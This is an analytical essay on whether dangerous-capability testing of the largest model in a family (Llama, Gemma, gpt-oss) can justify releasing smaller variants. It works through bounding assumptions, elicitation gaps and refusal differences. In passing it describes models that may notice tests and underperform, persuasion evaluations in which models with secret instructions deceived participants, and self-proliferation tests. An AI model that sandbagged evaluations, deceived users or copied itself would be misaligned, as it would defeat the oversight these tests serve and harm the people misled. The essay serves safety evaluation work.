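# Evaluating only the largest model in a family and extending safety clearance to smaller variants

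## Testing the largest model and clearing the rest

AI developers often release a model in several sizes at once under one name. Before release, they may test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could materially help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. These tests are slow and expensive, and some large developers do not repeat them for every size. They test the largest model, find it below the level at which their own policy requires extra safeguards, and treat the smaller ones as covered.

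Meta reasoned this way in the 2024 model card for its Llama 3.2 models (a model card is the document that describes a model at release). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same idea as a heuristic, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a threshold finding for only the larger of the two models in its title. The reasoning behind all three is that if the strongest member of the family cannot do the dangerous thing, the weaker members cannot either. That is often true, but it rests on several premises, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

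### Families, weights and thresholds

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes and with related data and training methods. Size means the number of parameters, which are the numerical values a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Gemma 3 ranges from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the gpt-oss models have about 117 billion and 21 billion. Most parameters are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably.

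A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and that users can remove the safeguards much more easily than they could on a model that runs only on a company's servers. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choosing.

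A developer might want to use one model's test results to clear fine-tuned versions, compressed copies, and distilled models, as well as smaller sizes. A distilled model is a small "student" trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

Testers cannot safely give an amateur a model to see whether they can build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as exam questions on how to synthesise a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as one that measures performance on proxy tasks to judge whether a model is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that unlocks severe harm. Where proxy tasks leave it unclear how much a real attacker would gain, testers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Scores on both kinds of test depend on elicitation,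 the effort testers make with prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do.

This level of ability is a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer deems additional safety measures necessary. Most of the company policies that the evaluation organisation METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain such thresholds.

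OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model can be released. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. No test score measures that directly, so OpenAI also sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI set it at 36.4%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert with a PhD. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has reached High, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For a model below High, the group can recommend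 no further action, which is what clearance means here. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is similar in that Google deems a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the listed capability levels.

### The inference and its premises

Writers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) call this kind of clearance an inability argument, because it rests on the claim that the model is too weak to do the harm, whatever its users try. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying primarily on such arguments at the time.

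*Safety Cases* (2024) lists what the argument requires. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted version of the model. The team must be about as inventive as the real attackers. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to complete for those plans to work. The model must fail the tasks even after being fine-tuned for them, and the fine-tuning must be good enough to bring out any ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable through any learning or modification while it is in use.

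All of that concerns a single model. Clearing a family takes one more step, and it helps to write the step down exactly.

Let L be the largest model in the family and S any smaller one. Let c(m,d) be the best performance that anyone with the expected access can get out of model m in a dangerous domain d, such as biology or hacking. Let T(d) be the threshold in that domain. The argument then runs:

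- The developer shows, by testing L, that c(L,d) < T(d).
- The developer assumes that c(S,d) ≤ c(L,d) for each smaller S.
- It follows that c(S,d) < T(d).

The assumed step is called the bounding assumption, and L is the reference model. The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, either L was not below the threshold or S was not bounded by L.

OpenAI's policy includes a version of the bounding assumption, based on whether a model is derived from a cleared one rather than on its size. Models that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a cleared model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". That exception works only if someone looks for evidence of such an increase. Google considers a model's size, along with its provenance, the kinds of input it handles and its general benchmark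 scores, when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment.

Extending clearance to smaller variants first requires that the larger model be at least as capable in each dangerous domain, not just on average. Larger models from the same recipe tend to score higher overall, but a model can lead on average and trail in one subject. Within the gpt-oss pair, OpenAI reports that the smaller model scored higher on one mathematics contest, 98.7% to 97.9%, but more than eight points lower on PhD-level science questions without tools. The mathematics result is weak evidence against the ordering, since the lead is under one point and both scores are nearly perfect. The contrast between the two results is more informative, because OpenAI attributes the science gap to the smaller model's size, which limits how much it knows. The ordering is therefore probably most reliable where the danger depends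 on obscure knowledge, and less reliable where it depends on long reasoning, which a small model can apparently learn to do very well.

The developer also needs the test to come close to L's true ceiling. The argument uses c(L,d), the best that anyone could get out of L, but a test yields only the best that the testers got. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own work, regarding any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps) where changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version did. If something similar holds between sizes, a patient user could get a small model to beat the score that hurried testers recorded for a large one, even though the large one is better under the same elicitation.

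Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If the larger model is better at noticing a test and underperforms as a result, the smaller model might score higher even when both are tested on the same day.

With open weights, "the best that anyone can get out of the model" includes what people get by training it further, so the ordering must still hold after that training. Testers can imitate it through adversarial fine-tuning, training the model as a malicious user might. But a result for L after such training bounds S only if the same training would not lift S above L. A small model is also much cheaper to train than a large one in the same family, so more people will try, with more kinds of data.

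S and L must also not differ in any other way that matters to risk. A threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on who has the model and under what supervision. Suppose a company offers L only through its own servers, where staff can monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses it, but publishes S for download. Tests that left out fine-tuning may have been adequate for L, because its users could not fine-tune it, but they are not adequate for S, whose users can. Even when both models are open, the small one may run on an ordinary laptop and the large one only on a specialised chip. That changes how many people can use the model in private, which capability scores don't measure.

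### Why the inference runs one way

If L scores above the threshold, S could still be above or below it, because the bounding assumption implies only that S is no better than L. If the threshold is 60 and L scores 75, for example, S might score 30 or 70. So the developer has to test S separately or give it the same safeguards as L.

If a test finds the smaller model above the threshold, and the bounding assumption holds, the larger one is above it too. Developers have less occasion to use this upward inference.

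This restriction matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would work for early systems but eventually fail as systems crossed the thresholds. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In such families, testing the largest model cannot clear the smaller ones for biological risk. The inference still works for families whose largest model is well below the thresholds. In practice, these are often open-weight families some way behind the leading models.

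### Capability and refusal

A model's capability is what it can do, and its refusal behaviour is how reliably it declines harmful requests. Developers train refusal separately, and the two can vary independently. A weak model may refuse nearly all harmful requests or hardly any.

Threshold tests try to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. A low score therefore doesn't measure how often the ordinary version of L refuses, let alone how often S does. Suppose L scores 45 in biology and refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests, while S scores 40 and refuses 80. The bounding assumption holds because S scores lower than L, but S still complies with more harmful requests.

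In real model families, refusal behavior does not vary consistently with size. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss models on its harder set of disallowed requests, and the smaller one did worse in eight of eleven categories and better in three. Meta warns developers that systems using smaller models will have "a different alignment profile" from those using larger ones.

For catastrophic harm, clearing a smaller variant because it lacks dangerous abilities doesn't depend on its refusals. The inability argument is supposed to hold even with every refusal removed, which makes it attractive for open-weight models. But lack of ability doesn't prevent many other harms, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and refusals provide most of the protection against them. Refusals also become critical when the largest model is above a capability threshold and the developer relies on safeguards to release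 it. Evidence that those safeguards work in the largest model doesn't show that they work in a smaller variant, so a developer who wants to rely on them there has to test them in that variant.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a single domain has a threshold of 60. The developer tests L thoroughly, but without further training, and it scores 45. S goes untested, but would have scored 40. The developer clears L based on its own score and S based on the bounding assumption, and both decisions appear correct.

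Now someone downloads S and trains it on material from the domain, which raises its score to 65. L, unchanged since its release, still scores 45. S is now over the threshold and twenty points above L, whose score was supposed to be the upper limit for S.

This comparison is unfair because it sets a trained S against an untrained L, so it doesn't show that the ordering has failed. If ordinary users could do this training, then c(S,d) was at least 65 from the day of release, and 40 was only S's starting level. Likewise, 45 may be only L's starting level. Finding out what went wrong requires training L the same way.

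Suppose L then reaches 72. The developer ranked the models correctly, since S's 65 is below L's 72, but was wrong to treat 45 as L's maximum score and should not have cleared either model without safeguards. Adversarially fine-tuning L before release would have revealed the problem for both models without fine-tuning S.

Suppose instead that L reaches only 58. The developer was right about L, which stays below 60 even after training. But the bounding assumption was false in this domain, and only testing S would have revealed that, however much more work the developer did on L.

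Both cases produce the same scores, 65 for the small model and 45 for the large one, but they call for opposite remedies. A third possibility is that the training needed data or computing power that ordinary users do not have, as when a company builds a specialist product on top of S. The 65 is then the score of what is effectively a new model, and the old result for L is not evidence about it.

The margin between L's score and the threshold, 15 points here, is what the developer has to spend on errors of both kinds. Let e be the score that L got in the test. Let δ be the amount by which the test fell short of L's ceiling, and ε the most by which S can exceed L in this domain. Then c(S,d) is at most e + δ + ε, and the clearance of S is sound as long as

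e + δ + ε < T(d), or equivalently δ + ε < T(d) − e.

With a shortfall of 8 and an excess of 4, S could reach 57 and the clearance stands. If the shortfall is 12 instead, S could reach 61 and the clearance fails. With a wide margin, the release decision can still be correct if the developer is slightly wrong about the ordering. With a thin margin, the decision depends on two quantities the developer has not measured, and testing S is then likely to be easier than arguing about ε.

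A safety margin measured in test points is useful only with an estimate of how much effort would close it, because fifteen points may be hard to gain on one proxy task but take only a weekend of fine-tuning on another. Google also builds in a margin of time. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them or test more often if progress suggests that the "safety buffer" has become too small. That works for a model on the company's own servers. A developer that releases open weights can change its policy later but can't change the copies already on other people's machines, so the margin on release day has to cover every improvement in elicitation and fine-tuning for as long as anyone uses the model.

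## Llama: from 405B to 1B and 3B

On 25 September 2024, Meta published the weights of two small text models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, meant for phones and similar devices. When compressed, the 1B model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and produces about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on an Android phone.

Meta based its assurances about chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks on tests of other models. Two months before Llama 3.2, it had released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The Llama 3.2 model card describes the new models as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of that family. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta cites uplift testing of the 70B and 405B models and says it has "determined" that this testing also applies to the 1B and 3B models. For cyberattacks, it cites tests of the 405B model alone and says, more tentatively, that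 it "broadly" believes they apply because the new models are smaller and less capable. Meta doesn't report testing the 1B or 3B model itself in either domain.

For child safety and general red-teaming, Meta does not argue that a good result for a large model covers a smaller one. It describes sessions in which experts tried to draw harmful outputs from its models, and it used their findings to improve safety training, but it doesn't name the model sizes they tested. Leaving out the size argument is sensible because this work mostly concerns refusal behaviour, which is the subject of Meta's warning about the alignment profile of small-model systems.

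*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) suggests reasons for that warning. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety examples in their training, and Meta found it harder to make them refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, so it used a different mix of safety data for each size. But the larger model did worse in a test of malicious requests to run code, where the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%.

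### The chemical and biological weapons study

In Meta's uplift study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience.

Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, which Meta equipped with web search, code execution, and a preloaded library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then graded each stage of each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. They reconciled their judgements through a Delphi process (rounds of structured feedback among experts), and Meta combined the grades into one score per plan.

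The teams with Llama did not do significantly better than the teams without it. This was true overall, for each model (70B and 405B), and for each type of scenario (chemical and biological). Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from chemical and biological weapons.

This study is a better test of the 405B model than a set of exam questions, because it measured what people could do with the model's help. But the participants only wrote plans and didn't have to carry them out in a laboratory. Meta says a power analysis showed that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't publish the number of teams, the size of the difference between the groups or a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell how large a benefit the study could have missed. Meta's account also doesn't mention fine-tuning the model on relevant material before the study.

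### The hacking studies

Meta published much more about its cyber tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an uplift study with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges.

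With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Individual results varied so much that neither change in phases completed was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole challenge, even with help.

Everyone did the unassisted hour first, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. Some people also ran short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, either of which could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the design could detect only large effects.

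A separate study imitated a ransomware attack without a human attacker. The model issued its own commands from one virtual machine to try to break into another with known vulnerabilities. Meta ran this test 20 times on the 70B model and 23 times on the 405B, although the Llama 3.2 card mentions only the 405B. Both models found open ports and services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed, and neither model got in. The researchers did not try advanced prompting methods, and they acknowledge that a skilled user who fine-tuned the model or built a better agent around it might get further.

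A third test, which Meta doesn't cite in the Llama 3.2 card, produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the bounding assumption. It measured spear phishing, the use of personally tailored messages to trick someone into compromising their own security. The 70B model succeeded in 24% of simulated attempts and the 405B model in only 14%. If both figures are based on the 250 test cases per model that Wan and colleagues describe, the gap is nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

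This result may be an artefact, because Llama 3 70B also played the victim and judged whether the attack had worked, and it may have been unusually receptive to its own style of persuasion. But the larger model still scored lower than the 70B on one of Meta's own tests of a dangerous capability.

### What a null result can establish for a 1B model

A finding of no significant uplift is easy to read as a finding of no uplift. What the study really gives is a range of effects compatible with the data, and only the top of that range is useful for clearing another model. Write u(m) for the true uplift from model m, and U for the upper confidence limit from the 405B study. If the bounding assumption holds for uplift, then

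u(1B) ≤ u(405B) ≤ U,

where the second step holds with whatever confidence the study supports. So the 1B model inherits U as its limit, and U is not zero. In the novices' case it must be above 22%, since a confidence interval contains its own estimate. Taken strictly, the cyber study shows that a 1B model wouldn't help novices by more than some figure above 22%, which is a weak thing to know about a model of that size.

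People believe the 1B model is harmless mainly because it is bad at nearly everything the attack would require. The 405B result supports this belief, since even a far stronger model with tools and a library of papers did not produce a clear benefit. Together, the two pieces of evidence are fairly convincing. The null result alone would be much weaker evidence if the untested model were almost as good as the tested one.

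However weak the small model is, the 405B studies do not settle questions about fine-tuning, refusals, or harms that depend more on volume than skill, such as sending passable scam messages to a million people from hardware that costs almost nothing to run.

### Is the small model really less capable?

In the Llama 3.2 model card, Meta compares the 1B and 3B models with Llama 3.1 8B, not with the 70B or 405B models it had tested for uplift. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 3B model scored 63.4 and the 8B model scored 69.4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both scored 32.8.

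The tie is weak evidence against the premise, even though GPQA covers the kind of science that matters for weapons. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and two models that are both close to guessing will score about the same even if one is much stronger on easier material. A compressed version of the 3B model scored 33.9, above both, which is most likely noise. For clearance, the low score matters more than the tie because it is direct evidence that the 3B model knows little advanced science.

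Comparing the small models with the 405B requires a second document, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* model card from December 2024, which has scores for the larger models and repeats those for the 8B model. The 8B scores on three tests are identical in both cards, so it is reasonable to compare results across them.

| Test | 3.2 1B | 3.2 3B | 3.1 8B | 3.1 70B | 3.3 70B | 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
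| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| MGSM (multilingual arithmetic problems) | 24.5 | 58.2 | 68.9 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

The 405B model has about 126 times as many parameters as the 3B and about 330 times as many as the 1B. The inference from a larger model to a smaller one is strongest when the gap is this large. To outperform the 405B on MATH, the 3B model would have to gain more than 26 points and the 1B more than 43. Ordinary differences in training recipe, luck in testing and modest fine-tuning are unlikely to produce gains that large. Because of this gap, the small models might still have been well below the threshold even if Meta's testers had missed much of what the 405B could do.

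The protection is weaker in narrow skills. On a test of rewriting text, the 1B model scored slightly above the 8B, 41.6 to 40.9, and scams depend mostly on fluent writing. Training for one subject can also make a small model much better at it, as DeepSeek showed a few months later by training small models on the outputs of a much stronger one.

The way Meta made the small models mostly supports its conclusion. It pruned them, which means removing parameters from a larger network, and then used distillation to recover some of the lost performance, training them to match the next-token predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Both of those models are weaker than the 405B on most tests, and one of them had been included in the weapons study.

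They were also trained on up to 9 trillion tokens of what Meta calls a "new mix" of public data, which could in principle have contained hazardous material that the 405B never saw. A 1B model is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from general public web text, but it would have taken a short test of the finished models' chemistry and biology knowledge to rule that out, not just calling them "derivatives".

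### Llama 3.3: a smaller model that overtakes the larger

Ten weeks later, Llama 3.3, a single 70B model, cast doubt on the premise. In the table, it beats the 405B on two of the three tests. It also scored 50.5 against the 405B's 49.0 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. That lead is only three questions out of 198, so it means little, but the MATH result is harder to dismiss. The 405B still led on tests that depend more on knowledge, such as MMLU Pro, where it scored 73.3 to Llama 3.3's 68.9.

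Meta reports no new uplift study for this model. It says it performed uplift testing for the "Llama 3 family of models" and describes the hacking study the same way, although participants in that study used only the 405B. A reader could easily assume from this wording that the studies included the new model. In the Llama 3.2 card, by contrast, Meta named the tested models and gave a reason for extending the results.

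There was still a decent argument for clearing Llama 3.3. The earlier 70B model had shown no significant uplift in the weapons study, and Llama 3.3 uses the same base model, with new fine-tuning that included more than 25 million synthetic examples. But this argument relies on results from an older version when the newer one is known to be better. Its MATH score rose from 68.0 to 77.0, so the earlier fine-tuning had left much of the base model's ability in math unused. Nobody knows whether the same was true in biology, and Meta could have found out with little effort by repeating at least the automated tests.

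### Llama 4: new tests, but on which model?

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick.

Extending the Llama 3 results to Llama 4 would have made no sense, because parameter count is a poor guide to capability across generations. Scout, with about a quarter of the 405B model's total parameters, scored 57.2 on GPQA Diamond to the older model's 49.0, and Maverick scored 69.8. Meta ran new evaluations, which its model card, *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, describes in general terms. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations". For hacking, it identified the abilities an attacker would need and built challenges to test for them, including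 automated attacks and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

It names the tested model only as "Llama 4" and gives no results. Meta may have tested both models, or tested only Maverick and assumed that Scout was covered. That assumption would have been plausible, since Maverick equals or beats Scout on every benchmark in the card. But Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the models differ in training as well as size. The OSAI Index, which tracks how openly developers document their models, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for Llama 4 that might have shown which models Meta tested.

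Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family, could not have served as the reference model because it was still training when Meta released Scout and Maverick. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta distilled the two smaller models from it.

### Meta's framework up to 2026

By then Meta had a formal policy, the Frontier AI Framework. Its first version, from February 2025, applied to models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so a smaller variant of an existing model would almost never qualify.

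The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), defines "Frontier AI" more broadly. A model counts if its training took at least 10^26 operations. It also counts if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models, in any one of the catastrophic risk domains, so a small model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at biology could qualify. The definition also includes models likely to equal or surpass one that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

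That leaves an odd gap if Meta finds that a large model is well over the threshold and then makes a smaller one that is a little weaker but still over it. Read literally, the framework doesn't cover the smaller model, even though the larger model's result can't clear it. The smaller model is not more capable than existing models, does not equal the dangerous one, and may have taken far less computing power to train. Meta could still choose to test it, and presumably would.

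The framework also has an explicit inheritance rule, but it covers modified models. If Meta makes a "non-material" change, such as light fine-tuning or connecting a tool, the company presumes that the result has the same risk level as the original and applies at least equivalent safeguards. A variant can therefore inherit a high-risk rating as well as a clearance. The rule doesn't mention smaller or distilled models. New training from scratch, a large increase in computing power or a material gain in capability in a dangerous domain can each require a new published report.

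Two other provisions would have changed the Llama 3.2 case. Before releasing a frontier model's weights, Meta now commits to training the model in the dangerous domain to estimate the most that users could get out of it. Its cyber assessment also begins with simple hacking challenges, and a model that stays below a 75% success rate within ten attempts in every category needs no harder tests. A 1B model would probably fail these challenges quickly, which would give direct evidence about that model without an inference from the 405B.

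Meta's reports on Muse Spark, the more capable model it announced alongside the new framework, are clearer about what it tested. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses that model directly for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three domains for the next version. For Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, Meta repeated only a "targeted subset" of the original evaluations, choosing those most relevant to the added reasoning ability, according to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta expected the variant to be stronger than the model it had already tested, so it used the earlier results as a starting point and ran new tests where it expected a difference.

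## Gemma: a stated rule and its exceptions

Google DeepMind made the same argument as Meta, but as a general rule instead of model by model. In its March 2025 report on Gemma 3, the third generation of its open-weight models, it adopted the heuristic that thorough testing of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". The company had published detailed dangerous-capability scores for the previous generation, but it published only a one-word result for Gemma 3. Its 2026 report and model card for Gemma 4 contain no dangerous-capability results.

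### Gemma 1 and 2: which sizes Google tested

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On its *Model Page* for them, Google lists tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and says the results met its internal thresholds. The technical report, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), contains no scores from such tests. In it, Google justifies the release mainly by arguing that Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because people could already use larger systems. Google argued much the same for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. This reasoning would allow the release of a dangerous model as long as an equally dangerous one was already available, so it isn't an inability argument.

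Google already applied a version of the later rule to Gemini, the model family it runs on its own servers. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google checked every version it released in its products for violations of its content policies, but ran dangerous-capability tests only on certain versions with "greater or new capabilities".

Gemma 2 came in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B. Google ran its hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation tests on the 27B model, and *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) has no scores for the 2B and 9B models. (Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and acquires the resources to keep running there.) Google also tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and called it low, but did not say which size it tested. The methods came from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong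 and colleagues, 2024), a study of Gemini 1.0.

In the hacking challenges, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret.

| Test | CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, the easier hacking suite (of 76) | 12 | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Google's own hacking suite (of 13) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hack the Box challenges (of 13) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
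| Self-proliferation milestones (of 45) | – | 22 | 16 | 25 |

CodeGemma is a first-generation Gemma model specialised for programming. Gemma 2 27B solved almost three times as many of the easier challenges as CodeGemma. This is consistent with larger models being more dangerous, but the two models also differ in generation and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It also doesn't show whether training on code made CodeGemma better at hacking than the ordinary Gemma 7B, for which Google gives no score. Anyone extending a clearance to a specialised variant, such as the medical model MedGemma, would want to know whether specialised training has that kind of effect.

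Gemma 2 27B also beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the easier hacking suite and the self-proliferation milestones, although Ultra is almost certainly much larger. The Gemma 3 rule sensibly refers to the more capable model rather than the larger one.

None of the models completed any of the ten self-proliferation tasks from start to finish. Gemma 2 27B failed even the easiest task, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. Google also estimated how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for each model to finish all the tasks. The estimates were 12,462 bits for Gemma 2 27B, 13,026 for Ultra and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For clearance, these estimates are more useful than a pass rate of zero because they give some idea of how far a model is from succeeding.

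Google had good reason to let the 27B's hacking results cover the 2B and 9B. The three models ranked in the same order on all 17 general benchmarks Google reports. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 2B scored 20.1, the 9B 40.2 and the 27B 51.8. The 27B's results would understate a smaller model's hacking ability only if that model were better at hacking than the 27B despite being much worse at programming.

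### Where the smaller Gemini did better

Phuong and colleagues tested more than one size of Gemini 1.0, which allows a rare check on whether larger models score higher. *Gemma 2* gives persuasion scores for two of the sizes, Pro and the larger Ultra. In one test, participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn new things, but the model had secret instructions to get them to do something else. Pro persuaded 43% of participants to click a suspicious link, and Ultra 18%. Ultra persuaded more participants than Pro to find someone's email address (18% against 4%) and to run obfuscated code (14% against 4%).

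In another test, the models argued for the wrong answer to a simple factual question. Pro shifted people's beliefs toward the wrong answer by 9% on average and Ultra by 1%, each with a margin of 4 points. Human persuaders shifted them by 23%.

In Meta's phishing test, Llama 3 70B also beat the larger 405B. The bounding assumption may be weakest for persuasion, perhaps because fluent conversation takes less ability than hacking and mid-sized models already have enough. Ultra's result may also reflect more frequent refusals to deceive people. The hacking evidence fits the assumption better. In *Gemini*, Google reports that Ultra could solve entry-level challenges but makes no such claim for Pro, and adds that every model struggled with challenges that needed longer planning.

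### What the Gemma 3 rule covered

Gemma 3 came in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B sizes. Google DeepMind gave it a "streamlined" set of evaluations and reserved in-depth testing for models that might pose a heightened risk. It reported no hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion results, even for the 27B. Google DeepMind therefore applied the rule to the whole family, including the 27B, so the reference model must have come from outside the family. It was presumably a Gemini model, but Google doesn't name it.

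Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on both mathematics tests in Google's comparison (89.0 to 86.5 and 60.3 to 52.0), but lower than Gemini 2.0 Pro on all ten benchmarks. Dangerous-capability results for 2.0 Pro would therefore support the clearance much better than results for 1.5 Pro.

Google couldn't have relied on the Gemma 2 results instead. Gemma 3 4B scored 75.6 on the MATH benchmark, 20 points more than Gemma 2 27B, the model Google had tested for dangerous capabilities the year before.

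Using a Gemini model as the reference also raises the problem of access, because Google publishes Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini on its own servers. Google acknowledged in *Gemma* that it couldn't prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes. Yet its Gemma 3 report describes safety-testing only the instruction-tuned models (the versions trained to follow requests), without first fine-tuning them on dangerous material.

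### The exception for science and mathematics

The same report contains an exception to the rule. Because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics, Google DeepMind gave it multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set of closed-ended questions on chemical hazards. It concluded that the models' knowledge in these domains was low. It didn't publish scores, name the sizes it tested or say what score would have raised concern.

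Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3*, made a slightly bigger claim. Farabet and Warkentin (2025) wrote that the tests examined the potential for misuse in creating harmful substances and indicated a "low risk level". They based this conclusion about what people could do with the model on tests of its knowledge.

A low score on a knowledge test is still worth having. Picking the right answer from a list is usually easier than producing it unprompted, so a model that can't recognise the answer probably can't supply it to a user. But to interpret the score, a reader has to allow for guessing. Suppose each question has k options, and the model knows a fraction p of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score s is then

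s = p + (1 − p)/k, which gives p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4%, so by this estimate it knew about 23% of the answers. The 12B scored 40.9% and knew about 21% by the same estimate, and the 4B scored 30.8% and knew about 8%. The 1B scored 19.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The estimate is crude, since a model can also rule out some wrong options, but it shows how much information Google left out by reporting only that knowledge was low.

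Even a published score on knowledge questions wouldn't show whether a model can help someone plan an experiment or work out why one failed. It also wouldn't show what the model could do after fine-tuning on the subject, or with a search engine and a library of papers, which Meta provided in its weapons study. A high score wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous either, because many people know the facts but couldn't build a weapon.

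Google had used a more demanding method in 2023. *Gemini* describes how experts read Gemini 1.0's answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of three fields (biological, radiological and nuclear) and judged how accurate the answers were and how actionable they would be for a non-expert.

The exception also fits awkwardly with the rule. If a stronger Gemini model had already passed the relevant tests, Gemma 3's improvement would not justify new ones, because Gemma 3 would still be the weaker model. Google evidently thought that Gemma 3 might not be weaker in science, or that an open-weight model needed its own check. Either would be a good reason for new tests, and either could apply to hacking too. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 20.4 to 29.7, slightly more than the rise from 34.3 to 42.4 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.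 Google reported new weapons-knowledge tests but no new hacking tests.

### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that some tests take a lot of human work. Google's persuasion tests for Gemma 2 consisted of four studies with human participants, so repeating them for all five sizes of Gemma 4 would take twenty studies. To measure how much help a model needs with self-proliferation, an expert has to work out what is missing wherever the model gets stuck. Outside groups that tested Gemini Ultra had access to it for several weeks.

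Few people can do this work well. A biologist who spends a week red-teaming a 1B model has less time for the newest Gemini model, where a new danger would probably appear first. In *Gemini*, Google calls its dangerous-capability tests an "early warning system", so it makes sense to focus them on the newest model.

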